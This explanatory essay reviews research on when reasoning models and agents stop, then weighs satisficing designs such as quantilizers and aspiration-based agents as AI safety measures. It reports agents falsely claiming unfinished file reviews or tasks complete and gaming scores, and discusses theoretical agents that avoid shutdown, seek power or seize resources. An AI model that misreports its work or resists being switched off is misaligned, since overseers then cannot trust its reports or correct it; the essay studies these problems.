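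In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a fixed penalty for each reasoning step sharply reduced accuracy on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. Spreading a set total penalty evenly over the steps gave an average accuracy of 53.4 per cent with 4,676 tokens, and varying the penalty from step to step gave the same accuracy with 3,486 tokens. Other developers use a smaller penalty on questions the model often gets wrong, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes. This protects accuracy on hard questions, but it also reduces the penalty for long reasoning on questions the model has no hope of answering.

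The cost explanation applies here too, except that the developer decides during training how much computing an answer is worth. The model will tend to stop where it learned to, even if computing later becomes cheaper or a user's question deserves much more of it. Some models partly solve this problem by letting the user choose how much effort they make.

Researchers can learn why a model stopped by making it continue. If its answers improve, it stopped too soon, perhaps because training penalized length. If they don't, either they were already right or the model probably lacks the ability to solve the problems. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues tried this in 2025 by replacing the end marker with the word "Wait". Accuracy on AIME rose from 50 to 57 per cent, or two more right answers out of 30, while accuracy on an easier set of problems hardly changed.

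Reasoning for longer cannot make up for every weakness in a language model. As of April 2026, apparently no language model had reached competition standard at chess by reasoning in words, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). A chess program follows the rules exactly as it looks ahead, but a language model can lose track of where the pieces are and build on its mistake.

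### What longer reasoning adds

*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested five reasoning models with no reasoning, with full reasoning and at many stopping points in between. The table shows the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

| Task | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Best stopping point, chosen in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science | 38.1% | 82.4% | 89.4% |
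| Writing code | 38.5% | 51.0% | 62.4% |
| Factual questions | 53.6% | 61.1% | 70.3% |

Reasoning helped on all three kinds of task. The last column can overstate how often the model reasoned for too long, because a question counts as solved there if the model was right at any of the points tried. Many of the factual questions had only two possible answers, and someone who guesses at random twice on such a question is right at least once 75 per cent of the time. However, Nguyen and colleagues did find, from repeated answers at random stopping points, that accuracy sometimes falls by more than chance would explain as reasoning continues.

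Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, measured how often a model loses a right answer by continuing to reason. They found 379 points at which a small model already had the right answer to a mathematics problem, and had it continue four times from each. Accuracy fell by only 3.6 percentage points on average, and at 348 of the points the model kept the right answer all four times. A few problems accounted for most of the losses.

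Many studies find that accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, but this can happen even when the extra reasoning helps, because models tend to finish easy problems first. Suppose a model is working on 100 problems and would get 70 right if it stopped after 1,000 tokens. By 2,000 tokens it has finished 60 easy problems, all correctly, and would get 15 of the other 40 right, up from 10 at 1,000 tokens. Accuracy on the problems still unfinished at each point has fallen from 70 per cent of 100 to 37.5 per cent of 40, although the extra reasoning corrected five answers and spoiled none.

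Zhou and colleagues found this effect in a model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy on its unfinished problems fell by 4.4 points. Answers to the problems still in progress improved by 20.0 points, but the model also finished easier problems, and their removal from the group lowered the average by 24.4 points. In all the settings they tested, which covered six models, every drop in accuracy had this cause.

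They also replayed stopping rules on problems they had set aside, with these results:

| Stopping rule | 1.5-billion-parameter model: accuracy | Tokens | 7-billion-parameter model: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the full budget | 77.3% | 2,808 | 77.5% | 3,015 |
| Stop at the best point, chosen in hindsight | 79.1% | 1,713 | 80.0% | 1,836 |
| Stop when intermediate answers agree | 65.5% | 1,625 | 61.3% | 1,535 |

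Even perfect stopping would gain only about two points of accuracy, or two more right answers out of 110 for one model and two out of 80 for the other, though it would also save 39 per cent of the tokens. Stopping once answers agree saves slightly more tokens but loses 12 to 16 points of accuracy, so a model can give the same wrong answer several times before it finds the right one. Both models were small, and larger ones may behave differently.

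Stopping a model just after it questions its answer is particularly likely to produce an error. Zhou and colleagues took 90 points where the small model had the right answer and inserted a sentence that claimed to have found an error and gave a wrong answer. The model was right 32 per cent of the time when made to answer immediately and 94 per cent of the time when allowed to continue, about as often as without the inserted sentence.

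Most published stopping methods do poorly. Nguyen and colleagues found that the model Qwen3.5-4B was right 80 per cent of the time on mathematics and science with full reasoning, and 47 per cent with none. Of ten stopping methods, one kept accuracy at 80 per cent but hardly shortened the reasoning. The others lowered accuracy to between 31 and 70 per cent.

Training a model to recognize when its answer has settled, so that it stops when more reasoning would add almost nothing, seems more promising. Brown, Fu and Russell (2026), in *Settle*, trained the end marker on finished pieces of reasoning, using the point where the answer stopped changing. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, the model used 40 per cent fewer tokens and lost half a percentage point of accuracy, which is a good trade-off for most purposes.

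Models can also abandon a line of reasoning too early even when they think for a long time. Yue Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that reasoning models often switch to a new approach before working out a promising one, and that most of the wrong answers they examined contained at least one approach that was on the right track. Accuracy improved when they made the model less likely to produce words that introduce a new approach, such as "alternatively". Counting tokens would not reveal this problem, because the model gives up too soon on each approach but keeps working on the question.

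### Committing early to a diagnosis

A doctor has to decide whether to wait for more evidence, whereas a mathematics problem comes with all the information needed to solve it. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave language models 1,050 medical cases, one finding at a time. After each finding, the model could either wait for the next one or choose one of ten diagnoses, which ended the case. Waiting carried no penalty. The researchers had marked the point in each case where the evidence left only one possible diagnosis.

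The smallest of the nine models, Qwen3-8B, answered before the evidence was sufficient in 99 per cent of cases. Larger and newer models answered early less often, but some kept waiting after the evidence was sufficient. In a later comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 never answered in about 60 per cent of cases, so its accuracy was only 34 per cent. When Feng and colleagues added software that looked up relevant medical knowledge and checked the evidence for each proposed diagnosis, the model's accuracy reached 85 per cent.

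Extended reasoning raised the share of early answers to between 94 and 99.7 per cent in the seven models tested with it, and accuracy fell in six. In Qwen3.8-27B, for example, the share of early answers rose from 37 to 94 per cent and accuracy fell from 73 to 37 per cent. Thinking longer about two or three findings may have made a model more confident in the diagnosis they suggested without helping it identify what information was missing.

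These errors seem to come from a habit of answering that the models acquired outside the task. Lack of knowledge does not explain them well, because accuracy on the cases the models had answered early rose by 30 to 48 points when they could not answer until the evidence was sufficient. A penalty for waiting does not explain them either, at least within the task, because there was none.

Exams are a likely source of AI models' tendency to settle on an answer too early. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from multiple-choice medical questions and told five models that they could decline to answer. Depending on the model and the set of questions, the models still chose a wrong option 53 to 82 per cent of the time. Telling them to be cautious reduced the average from about 70 to 48 per cent. Always picking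 the most plausible option works well in an exam, where one of the options is nearly always right, but badly in a clinic, where the right answer may not be on the list yet. This is a failure of ecological rationality, because the rule suits the environment where the model probably learned it but not the one where people use the model.

Language models that have to ask for evidence can stop before they have enough. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases, each in three rounds. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68 per cent. Models obtained about 57 per cent of the available information in the first and second rounds but only 26 per cent in the third, when they needed genetic results to choose a treatment. Models that obtained more information tended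 to score higher, with a correlation of 0.69.

That correlation doesn't prove that asking for more would have helped, because a model that knows more medicine may also know better what to ask for. Asking was also risky, because the test ended a case after too many invalid requests. The blocking experiment is stronger evidence, because Feng and colleagues changed when the model could answer and left everything else the same.

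### Declaring unfinished work complete

An agent is an AI system that carries out a long task by using tools, for example to open files and run programs. It must decide for itself when it has finished. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve current models to review collections of files. In 68 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 53 per cent of these incomplete runs, the agent claimed that its review was complete, and in another 28 per cent it did not mention the gap.

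The agents could have read more, as every collection was small enough for the model to take in at once. Six of the models were also more likely to read every file when the researchers required them to share the work with other agents. To save effort, an agent might reasonably skip files that look unimportant, but it should then report this, and agents did so in only a fifth of the incomplete reviews. Skipping files also did harm, as agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32 per cent for agents that opened every file.

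Smyth and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training may reward the appearance of finishing. If a grader sees only the final report, a false claim of completeness can score as well as a complete review and takes far less work. If they are right, false claims should be more common on harder tasks, where finishing takes more effort. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found the reverse among agents working with simulated personal apps, which made more false claims on easier tasks, often after very little exploration.

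Satisficing means stopping at a result that is good enough, as Simon's house seller does when he accepts an offer that meets his standard. AI agents in one study often stopped without such a result. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) examined ten models acting in simulated physical environments and found that 65 to 88 per cent of their false reports of success came when they had made no progress at all. When they reached the goal and correctly reported it, the report came less than two steps later on average. Some agents under evaluation have also pursued a high score by means that their designers did not intend, which counts against treating present systems as satisficers.

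How often agents stop too soon depends heavily on the set-up. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), agents had to report their progress as they worked, and only 1.6 per cent of runs ended with a premature claim of completion. The newest models may judge their own work better. *CodeActionBench* (2026) tested three agents on robot tasks, and the one using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ended its attempts with a correct judgement most often. But false claims of success still made up 15 to 34 per cent of failures, depending on the agent.

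## Whether artificial agents that accept good enough would be safer

People who worry about much more capable AI agents tend to fear that one will pursue its goal far beyond anything its designers had in mind, although the agents of 2026 often stop before they have finished. Skilled used-car dealers and fire commanders accept a result that is good enough and move on. Some researchers therefore hope to make powerful agents safer by building them to do the same.

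The hope depends on four premises:

1. Skilled people achieve a great deal without maximizing.
2. They do not stop early merely because they can't do better.
3. Whatever makes stopping early sensible for them would also make it sensible for machines more capable than people.
4. An agent that does not maximize lacks the dangers of extreme optimization.

### From human experts to machines

Skilled people clearly achieve a great deal by accepting good enough options, as Klein's fire officers did, although nobody can say how much they gave up by stopping their search early.

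Whether a machine would have the same reason to accept good enough depends on why people do. If people accept it only because their limits keep them from doing better, their example gives a machine without those limits no reason to do the same. A program that searches every line a few moves deep, for instance, would have found the shorter checkmate that Bilalić's chess players missed.

If search costs explain why people accept good enough, a machine would also stop early, but its threshold would be much higher because thresholds rise as search costs fall. If waiting for an offer cost the house seller a millionth as much, he would hold out for $19,998 instead of $18,000. A machine that sets its threshold this way is a maximizer that accounts for search costs, and when computing is cheap it will behave almost exactly like a maximizer that ignores them.

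The environment explanation gives the most support to the hope that satisficing agents would be safer, because simple rules could keep their advantage wherever uncertainty remains. But it explains only why an agent would use a simple method. An investor who divides her money equally among 25 companies, because more elaborate methods earn less, still wants to earn as much as she can. A machine could likewise use simple rules to pursue a goal with no upper limit.

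All three explanations are about when people stop searching, not whether their goals can be fully satisfied. The dealer who cuts his prices every 24 days would still like more profit. He refrains from burning down a rival's showroom because he cares about other people, fears prison and wouldn't know how to get away with it, not because of his pricing rule. A machine that copied only that rule would have none of these restraints.

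There is therefore little reason to expect capable machines to accept good enough solutions by default. Designers could build machines that do, but this would be worth the lost performance only if those machines were safer.

### A fixed number of paperclips

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an agent with a modest goal may still take extreme actions. Suppose an agent's goal is to make at least a million paperclips. An outcome with at least a million is worth 1 and any other is worth 0, so extra paperclips add no value. The agent picks the action with the highest expected value, which here is the probability that at least a million paperclips exist.

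Suppose an agent's goal is to make a million paperclips. It makes them and counts them, but its counter might be faulty, so it puts the probability that it has succeeded at 0.99. Recounting with a better instrument would raise this to 0.999, a gain of 0.009. Guarding the warehouse against thieves might raise it to 0.9999, a gain of 0.0009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, and nothing in the goal counts against taking another step. A sufficiently capable agent could therefore go on acquiring instruments, guards and spare factories indefinitely, even though the paperclips already exist.

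Penalizing the agent for using resources would stop it. If each step carried a penalty of 0.001 on the same scale, the agent would recount the paperclips but leave the warehouse unguarded. But the penalty has to cover everything people would mind. An agent penalized for using steel and electricity, but not for the harm it does, would still take steps that carry a small penalty but are terrible for its neighbours.

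Bostrom's agent is a maximizer with a satiable goal. A satisficer might accept any plan with at least a 0.99 chance of success, and it would have no reason to recount the paperclips. But it could still choose a dangerous way to make them. Suppose that running its own factory for a month would succeed with probability 0.995, and seizing every steelworks in the country would succeed with probability 0.9999. Both plans meet the threshold, so the agent takes whichever it finds first. If the designers had set the threshold at 0.999 to be cautious, only seizing the steelworks would meet it.

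A fire commander can usually take the first workable plan safely because experience brings ordinary plans to mind first. A rule about when to stop doesn't give a machine that experience, so the machine's search might begin anywhere. The size of the goal also matters, because an agent that needed a few trillion paperclips would come into conflict with people over steel long before it reached its goal.

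### A satisficer that builds a maximizer

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, argued in 2011 that a satisficer could reach its target level by building a maximizer with the same goal. If some plan reaches that level, the maximizer would do at least as well because it always picks the best plan available, so building one is also good enough. The satisficer may well choose this option if the direct plan is long and complicated and writing or rewriting a program is easy. Armstrong concluded that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximizers unless their designers find a very reliable way to ban every version of this plan.

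A reader of his argument gave a case in which a satisficer has to become a maximizer. A house sale illustrates it. Suppose an agent accepts any plan that will bring in at least $18,000 on average, and a coin toss decides which buyers turn up. On tails, a single buyer offers $16,000. On heads, one buyer offers $18,000 and, if the agent refuses, another offers $20,000. The agent can foresee that on heads it would take the $18,000, since that meets its level. It would then get only $17,000 on average, which isn't enough. The only plan that reaches $18,000 on average is to rewrite itself as a maximizer, which would hold out for the $20,000.

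A satisficer might build or become a maximizer, but Armstrong's argument doesn't show that every satisficer will. Satisficing gives the agent no preference for doing so, and an agent that can easily reach its level by ordinary means, and considers those first, would seldom need to build a maximizer. It would also have to give the maximizer the right goal, which might be as hard for it as it is for people. Still, the argument is a good reason not to rely on satisficing alone for safety, particularly now that AI agents can hand work to other agents.

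### Why many goals favour keeping options open

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) studied whether agents that don't maximize would tend to seek power. An agent has power, roughly, when it can still bring about many different outcomes.

One example uses the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can finish with either a cherry or an apple. The agent's goal gives these three outcomes the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order, so there are six possible goals. A maximizer always picks the outcome worth 10. A satisficer that accepts any outcome worth at least 3 picks at random between the outcomes worth 10 and 5.

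| Decision rule | Goals under which Pac-Man always survives | Goals with an even chance | Goals under which he always dies | Average chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 | 67% |
| Pick any outcome worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 67% |
| Pick the worst outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 | 67% |

The averages are identical because the three outcomes count equally across the six goals, and Pac-Man has to stay alive to reach two of those outcomes. With 500 ways to survive and one way to die, the average chance of survival would be 500 in 501 under all three rules.

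Turner and Tadepalli proved a general version of this result for any rule that depends only on the expected values of the outcomes. Suppose one set of outcomes contains *n* copies of another, as the two fruits are two copies of death. Then, of all the ways to shuffle a given set of values among the outcomes, at least *n* times as many favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. This is worrying if "death" stands for letting people switch an agent off, because most goals would then favour avoiding it, and accepting good enough would not help.

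The theorem counts every arrangement of values equally, but designers don't choose goals at random, and a carefully chosen goal may be one of the minority under which an agent does best by being switched off. Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results do not prove that people will build power-seeking agents, and that an agent whose aims match people's may have good reasons to stay switched on.

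The agent must also be able to bring about the outcomes. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an older learning algorithm called DQN never learned to leave the first room, so changing its reward could not have sent it to another room. Turner and Tadepalli expect that better algorithms will be easier to redirect, and therefore more likely to seek power. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes this prediction only to the extent that trained systems optimize the reward their designers specified.

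The theorem's most useful assumption for designers is that the rule depends only on expected values. It doesn't cover a rule that also considers how often trustworthy people would take an action or what else the action would change.

### Choosing at random from what trusted people do

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule of this kind, the *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a four-step procedure that starts from a distribution of actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one.

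1. List the possible actions with their probabilities under the trusted distribution.
2. Rank them by expected value for the agent's goal.
3. Keep the highest-ranked actions that together have a probability of *q*.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

If *q* is 1, the quantilizer imitates the trusted people. As *q* shrinks towards zero, it gets closer to picking the best action that any of them might take.

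Discarding the lower-ranked actions makes the remaining ones more likely, but by a factor of at most 1/*q*. The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution. Suppose *q* is 0.01 and trusted people take some disastrous action one time in a million. Even if that action scores highest, the quantilizer will take it at most one time in 10,000, whereas a maximizer would take it every time.

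The designers don't have to know in advance which action is disastrous, as long as the trusted people rarely take it. *When to use quantilization* gives the intuition that a teacher stating a goal may forget to mention some mistakes, but shouldn't leave out those she often makes herself. The limit also applies to Armstrong's worry. If trusted people would hand the task to a maximizer one time in a million, the quantilizer will do so at most one time in 10,000.

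Turner and Tadepalli's result applies to quantilizers only when every outcome starts out equally likely. Suppose an agent can let people switch it off or avoid this in one of two ways, and that trusted agents comply 98 per cent of the time and use each way of avoiding it 1 per cent of the time. A quantilizer with a *q* of 0.5 chooses at random from the half of this distribution that its goal ranks highest. Even if the goal ranks being switched off last, the two ways of avoiding it make up only 2 of those 50 percentage points, so the quantilizer complies 96 per cent of the time. If the three options had been equally likely to begin with, it would never comply.

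### Where the quantilizer's guarantee runs out

The limit applies to each choice separately, so the total risk grows with the number of choices. If each choice has a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 choices is about 63 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent for a trusted person making the same number of choices. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games like this. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives a reasonably efficient way to calculate the policy, but it assumes that the designers have a complete model of how each action changes the situation.

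Choosing *q* is also difficult. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) expresses the guarantee as the agent's average score on its stated goal minus *k*/*q*, where *k* is the average harm done by trusted people that the stated goal doesn't count. Suppose *k* is 0.1 and the trusted people score 3 on average, while the best tenth of their actions score 5 and the best hundredth score 6. The guarantee is then 2.9 when *q* is 1, 4 when *q* is 0.1, and −4 when *q* is 0.01.

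| Fraction kept, *q* | Average score | Most harm the goal could leave out, on average | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 10 | −4 |

Moderate selection gives a better guarantee than imitation, but harder selection gives a much worse one. Designers would need a rough idea of *k* to choose a good level of selection, even though *k* measures harms they forgot to include.

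The guarantee also assumes that the stated score may overstate how good an action is but can understate it only to a limited degree. Carey shows that if the error has no limit in either direction, only imitation still has a guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers on three games with misleading scores. In one, the aim was to drive a car to a finishing line quickly, but the score rewarded being further to the right, so a maximizing agent parked on the right-hand hill. In another, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards but scored points for leaning forwards, and the maximizing agent fell over. In the third, a pinball player could score points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey treated as cheating.

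The quantilizers learned from between 380 and 3,835 human attempts at each game and beat the maximizers in all three. A quantilizer that learned from the best 1 per cent of attempts also did much better than the imitator at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator at driving and pinball. The theory's guarantee applied only to pinball, so it did not predict where the method would work best. The games are simple, and Carey trained each agent only five times.

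Training a quantilizer for large tasks is an open problem, according to a researcher writing for Forethought, a research organization. One approach would be to have a system that imitates people propose 1,000 plans, rank them and pick one of the top ten at random. If the system imitated rare actions accurately, no plan would be more than 100 times as likely as it would be if people were choosing, but that accuracy is hard to check. A designer would have to see about three million proposals without a disaster to be 95 per cent confident that disasters come up less than once in a million.

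The same researcher prefers agents for whom each extra unit of what they want is worth less than the one before. These agents still maximize expected value, but they avoid big gambles. If an agent values money at its square root, a guaranteed $100 is worth 10 to it and a 1 per cent chance of $250,000 is worth only 5, so it takes the $100. Such an agent might accept payment for revealing that it has dangerous aims instead of gambling on a rebellion. But if it became capable enough for the $250,000 gamble to succeed 90 per cent of the time, the gamble would be worth 450 and the agent would take it.

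### Aiming for a range

SatisfIA, a project that the mathematician Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, develops agents that must bring the expected total of some quantity to a target or into an acceptable range, rather than maximize anything. *Aspiration based designs 1 informal introduction* explains that Heitzig's group wanted to avoid ranking actions by how much value they produce, which a quantilizer still does.

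Suppose an agent has to give a field 60 units of water over a season. *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* describes the simplest version of the method, which works roughly like this.

1. For each action available today, work out the lowest and highest expected totals that the agent could still reach afterwards. Suppose these are 0 and 40 for a drip pipe, 30 and 80 for a sprinkler, and 70 and 120 for a river pump.
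2. Choose an action on other grounds, such as safety.
3. If the target is within that action's reach, take the action. The agent could choose the sprinkler and still aim for 60.
4. If not, mix it with an action that errs in the other direction. The drip pipe can reach at most 40, so the agent could use it a third of the time, aiming for 40, and the pump two-thirds of the time, aiming for 70. The average is 60.
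5. After the action, see what has happened and set a new target in the same relative position. For the sprinkler, 60 is three-fifths of the way from 30 to 80. If a dry week leaves totals of 30 to 50 within reach, the new target is 42. If a wet week leaves 30 to 110, it is 78.
6. Repeat until the season ends.

If dry and wet weeks are equally likely, the average is again 60. The method guarantees that the average meets the target whenever the target is achievable, but it does not guarantee that any single season will meet it. If the field floods at 75 units, this agent could ruin the crop in half of all seasons and still do what its designers asked.

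*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that handles ranges and several quantities at once. For example, a shopping agent might have to buy ten oranges and apples in any combination for no more than 10 euros. As the agent acts, it shifts its range to fit what each action can achieve and shrinks the range if necessary. Designers can also ask it to prefer actions that make the total less variable, which would help the farmer.

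Many actions usually fit the range, which leaves room for safety rules. Dima and colleagues' suggestions include staying close to what people normally do and avoiding positions from which the agent could make the world very unpredictable if it malfunctioned. If each action has a certain result, and the agent could bring about 8 different futures from one position and 1,024 from another, this potential unpredictability is 3 bits for the first position and 10 for the second. An agent that prefers the first position does the opposite of what Turner and Tadepalli's theorem predicts for most goals. Dima and colleagues advise against having the agent follow even these rules to the maximum, and suggest using them to make some actions more likely than others.

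This design answers some of the earlier worries. Unlike Bostrom's paperclip maker, an agent that already expects a total within its range gains nothing by becoming more certain of it. It also has no use for a machine that maximizes the amount of water, since that would overshoot. But the range alone doesn't stop the agent from seizing control of the river to deliver exactly 60 units. Only the safety rules make that unlikely, so the design's safety depends on how well they work.

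### What tests have shown so far

Dima and colleagues assume that the agent knows every possible situation, every action and the probability of every result, and that it never returns to an earlier situation. Artinger and colleagues would call this a problem of risk. The agent could therefore maximize if its designers wanted it to, and its restraint takes little calculation. A farmer's agent in the real world would face uncertainty, and the guarantee would hold only to the extent that its model was accurate.

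Dima and colleagues ran computer experiments on random simulated worlds with two actions at each step. They tested how quickly the method finds the policies it needs, but not whether the agent was safer than a maximizer. They also report early signs that an agent could learn to use the method for a single quantity without knowing the probabilities in advance.

Shinriki and colleagues tested satisficing agents that have to learn. An agent following their rule makes the same choices as one that estimates how good each option is by mixing the option's actual results with the aspiration level. The smaller the share of the agent's total experience that comes from an option, the closer that option's estimate is to the aspiration level.

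Suppose the level is 90 per cent and an option that the agent used for 20 of its first 40 tries succeeded only 30 per cent of the time. The agent's estimate for that option is 60 per cent, halfway between 30 and 90. If the agent then avoids the option until it has made 400 tries in all, the estimate rises to 87 per cent, although the option has not improved. If nothing else reaches 90 per cent, the agent will eventually try it again, which is harmless in a game but not if the option is a dangerous chemical process.

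### Performance and competition

A quantilizer has to accept a weaker limit on harm to succeed at harder tasks. Suppose the only cure for a disease is a plan that a human researcher would think of once in a billion attempts. The quantilizer needs a *q* of about one in a billion to have a good chance of choosing that plan. At that setting, the limit on its expected harm is a billion times that of the trusted researchers, which is too weak to rule out a disaster that the researchers would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing. A quantilizer is therefore safest on tasks that people could nearly do themselves, and it can never take an action that they would have no chance of thinking of.

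Companies may also have reason to choose a riskier setting than the public would want. In the earlier example with a *k* of 0.1, the guaranteed result was 4 with the safer setting (*q* = 0.1) and −4 with the riskier one (*q* = 0.01). If the company selling the agent bore only 5 per cent of the harm, its own guaranteed result would be 5 − 0.05 = 4.95 with the safer setting and 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 with the riskier one, so it would choose the riskier one. If its rivals did the same, a more cautious company would lose customers to them.

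The pressure to use maximizing agents depends on the task. A tax return only needs to be correct and on time, so an agent that stops there does as well as one that keeps optimizing. In chess, financial trading or war, the result depends on beating someone else, so what counts as good enough rises with the strength of the opponent. A quantilizer that imitated grandmasters would lose to Stockfish, and a general whose opponents used maximizing agents would have good reason to want one too.
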